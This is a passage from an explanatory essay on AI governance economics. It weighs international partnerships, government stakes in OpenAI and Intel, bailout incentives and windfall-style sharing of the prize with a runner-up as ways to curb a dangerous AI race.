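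The other 86% of the world's people would have no say. Belfield leaves out China because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high, so the most important international race would continue. The partnership might still make that race less intense. A longer lead would give the members more time for safety work, and they would struggle to hide a training run that several governments and companies knew about. China would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and the members could show it edited risk assessments or even allow inspections.

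On the other hand, China would face an alliance of rich countries that was also keeping the best chips from it, and Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened. If it sped up its own programme in response, the alliance's members might have to hurry too, as a national project might.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a much looser partnership, in which a company would tell the government about its most capable internal systems in return for energy and better security. Companies use such systems internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them, so outsiders may not know what the systems can do. A worried government would get an earlier warning, but the extra energy could also help the company develop AI faster, and the company would bear no more of the cost of a catastrophe than it does now.

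### Giving the public a share of the profits

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every American a stake in the growth of AI. Altman had suggested in 2025 donating OpenAI shares to such a fund, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that he had offered the government 5% of the company and wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up the same share. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, which relays that report, adds that Congress would probably have to approve any deal. Neither side had announced a deal by early December.

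OpenAI had hoped to raise money in the autumn at a valuation of $1.4tn, which would have made a 5% stake worth $70bn. It settled for $1.25tn, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5bn, or about $180 for each American.

This would do nothing to make OpenAI more careful. Its other shareholders would keep 95% of any gain and bear 95% of any loss, so their break-even risk would be

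0.95G / (0.95G + 0.95L) = G / (G + L)

which is exactly what it was before. In the $10tn epidemic, all the shareholders together would still lose at most $1.25tn, or 12.5% of the harm. The government would simply own a twentieth of the shares that became worthless.

A passive public stake would move the government's incentives towards the firms', rather than the reverse. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the government a 5% stake, worth about $137.5bn in total, and a compulsory pause then cut the value of both companies by a tenth. The public fund would lose nearly $14bn, and everyone could see that loss in its accounts, but no accounts would record a catastrophe that the pause had prevented.

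How far it moves them is less clear. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which is like owning a non-voting fifth of every profitable company. A 5% stake would add only about four percentage points to its share of a company's profits. But OpenAI is losing money, so most of that tax is a long way off, whereas a new safety rule would affect the value of the shares immediately.

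It also matters which companies the government owns shares in. In the earlier example, a developer that releases a month early takes $5bn of profit from its rival. The government would gain $250m from those contracts if it owned 5% of only that developer, but nothing if it owned 5% of both. This is a good reason to prefer Altman's idea of equal stakes in every leading company to a stake in OpenAI alone.

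### When the owner is also the regulator

The US government already owns part of a chipmaker. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9bn, most of which came from grants awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, according to finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026). The stake comes with no board seat, and the Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with some exceptions, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*.

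The government's Intel shares were worth about $61bn at their peak in June 2026 and $24bn in early November, counting shares that Intel has set aside but not yet handed over (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*). An official considering a rule that would hurt Intel now has to think about a public investment that has already fallen $37bn from its peak.

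A government can favour a company even as a passive shareholder. While negotiating the deal, a government lawyer told Intel to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers, according to company notes described in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*. Any such help would come partly at the expense of Intel's competitors, an objection also made in the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The same article reports that the government has since taken stakes in dozens of public companies. In December, Trump also suggested buying part of Nvidia, though no talks had taken place.

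A share of sales can create an even more direct conflict. A shareholder lawsuit against Nvidia's directors concerns arrangements that would give the government 15% of some of the company's sales in China and 25% of sales of more advanced chips. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal rules. If the government does collect 25%, it will receive $2.5bn from every $10bn of advanced chips sold to China, the country it says it must beat.

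Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes ways to limit such conflicts. A separate public fund, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The fund would have few votes or none, and the company would get no exemption from liability, competition law or safety rules. These are sensible protections for the regulator, but a fund with no votes and a duty to make money couldn't make the company safer.

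Ordinary shareholder votes might not help much. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters, so a government with 5% of the shares couldn't outvote them. A "golden share", which lets its owner veto particular decisions, would be more powerful. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a dangerous release without giving it any of the profit from that release. But the government would still have to want to block the release, and a law could give it the same power without any shares.

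Intel's deal also gives the government a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up too much of its chipmaking business. At November's share price, using the warrant in full would cost the other shareholders roughly $8bn. A similar warrant might let the government take another 5% of OpenAI for nothing if the company released a model before outside evaluators had finished testing it. The other shareholders would then lose about $60bn, even if the company had no spare cash. Unlike a simple donation of shares, this penalty would give them a reason to be careful.

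### Would the government rescue a company it partly owned?

A government that owns shares in a developer has an extra reason to rescue it from failure, and a developer that expects a rescue may take more risks. The firm from the earlier examples, with $0.5tn to gain and $1tn to lose, has a break-even risk of one in three. If its shareholders expect a rescue to halve their loss, the break-even risk rises to one in two.

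A developer might need a financial rescue long before any catastrophe. OpenAI took in about $10bn in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Kalash warns that a public stake could become a "backdoor bailout", in which taxpayers cover the losses from bad years while investors keep the profits from good ones.

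Governments also rescue companies they don't own, as the United States did with AIG in 2008. That rescue cost AIG's shareholders most of their money but paid its creditors. If a government rescued an AI developer on similar terms, the shareholders would still have reason to fear failure, but banks and cloud companies would have less reason to avoid a reckless developer. Such a developer could then borrow money and rent computers more cheaply than its risks justify.

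Kalash wants any public investment to rule out automatic rescue. That promise would be hard to keep if hospitals or the armed forces depended on the company's models. He also suggests the company guarantee continued service to critical public users and leave essential parts of its systems with an independent custodian. If someone else could keep the service running, the government would find it easier to let the company fail.

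### Sharing the prize with the runner-up

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI developers to donate much of their profits if those profits became enormous compared with the world economy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that developers would benefit from signing in a wide range of situations, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

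The original clause was meant to benefit humanity in general, but Tan uses it more narrowly, to pay the competitor that comes second. In his model, ruin costs each player the same no matter who deploys AGI, so they race because first place pays more than second. The table uses the earlier figures, in which AGI is worth $10tn, costs $1tn to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. It treats the players as companies and assumes that a public shareholder bears its share of the deployment cost.

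| Arrangement | How much more first place is worth than second |
|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | $7tn |
| The government owns 5% of each company | $6.65tn |
| The government owns 50% of each company | $3.5tn |
| The winner gives 44% of the prize to the runner-up | −$0.04tn |

A dollar that goes to the government closes half as much of the gap between winning and losing as a dollar that goes to the runner-up, because it reduces the winner's payoff but still leaves the loser with nothing. The companies would still race even if the government owned half of each, whereas giving the runner-up 44% would remove the reason to deploy first.

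Tan also calculates the share that would prevent deployment until AGI was worth its risk to both players. It is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where π is the chance that AGI is safe, D is the cost of ruin to each player and I is the cost of deployment. If D is $100tn, the runner-up needs about 48.8% of the prize. If D is $1,000tn, it needs 49.9%. Sharing is much more practical than Tan's double liability, because a winner could pay the runner-up out of the prize.

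An equal split would create a smaller problem. Each player would rather let the other pay the $1tn to deploy AGI, so both might wait even after it had become very safe. Tan thinks this is acceptable, since people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If the players also split the cost, each would want to deploy AGI only if it was worth at least $51.25tn, the point at which the two would benefit overall. If the players were the United States and China, that would amount to a joint project, which Belfield considers neither feasible nor desirable.

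Sharing the prize would also make monitoring safer. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while AGI is far off, because each side can see that the other isn't close. When AGI is near, however, monitoring could show the slower side that it is about to lose and provoke it into deploying an unsafe system. A guaranteed share would give that side less reason to do so.

But a winner might refuse to pay. Courts could enforce a contract between two American companies, if they didn't strike it down as a cartel, but nobody could force a state with overwhelming military superiority to hand over half its gains. Power is also harder to divide than money. Suppose $6tn of AGI's $10tn value comes from power over the rival and $4tn from income. Even if the winner gave up all the income, the runner-up would get only 40% of the total value, which isn't enough to stop the race.

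Sharing also fails if each side thinks its own AGI is safer. The state in the earlier example puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%. If ruin would cost it $100tn, it would be $9.5tn better off deploying first, even with an equal split of the prize.

Companies that shared everything equally could still deploy AGI far too early, because most of the victims would be other people. If two companies would each lose only $1tn in a catastrophe and they split both the prize and the cost of deployment, they would have no reason to race each other. Each would still want to deploy as soon as AGI was worth $1.75tn, accepting a 20% chance of ruining everyone else.
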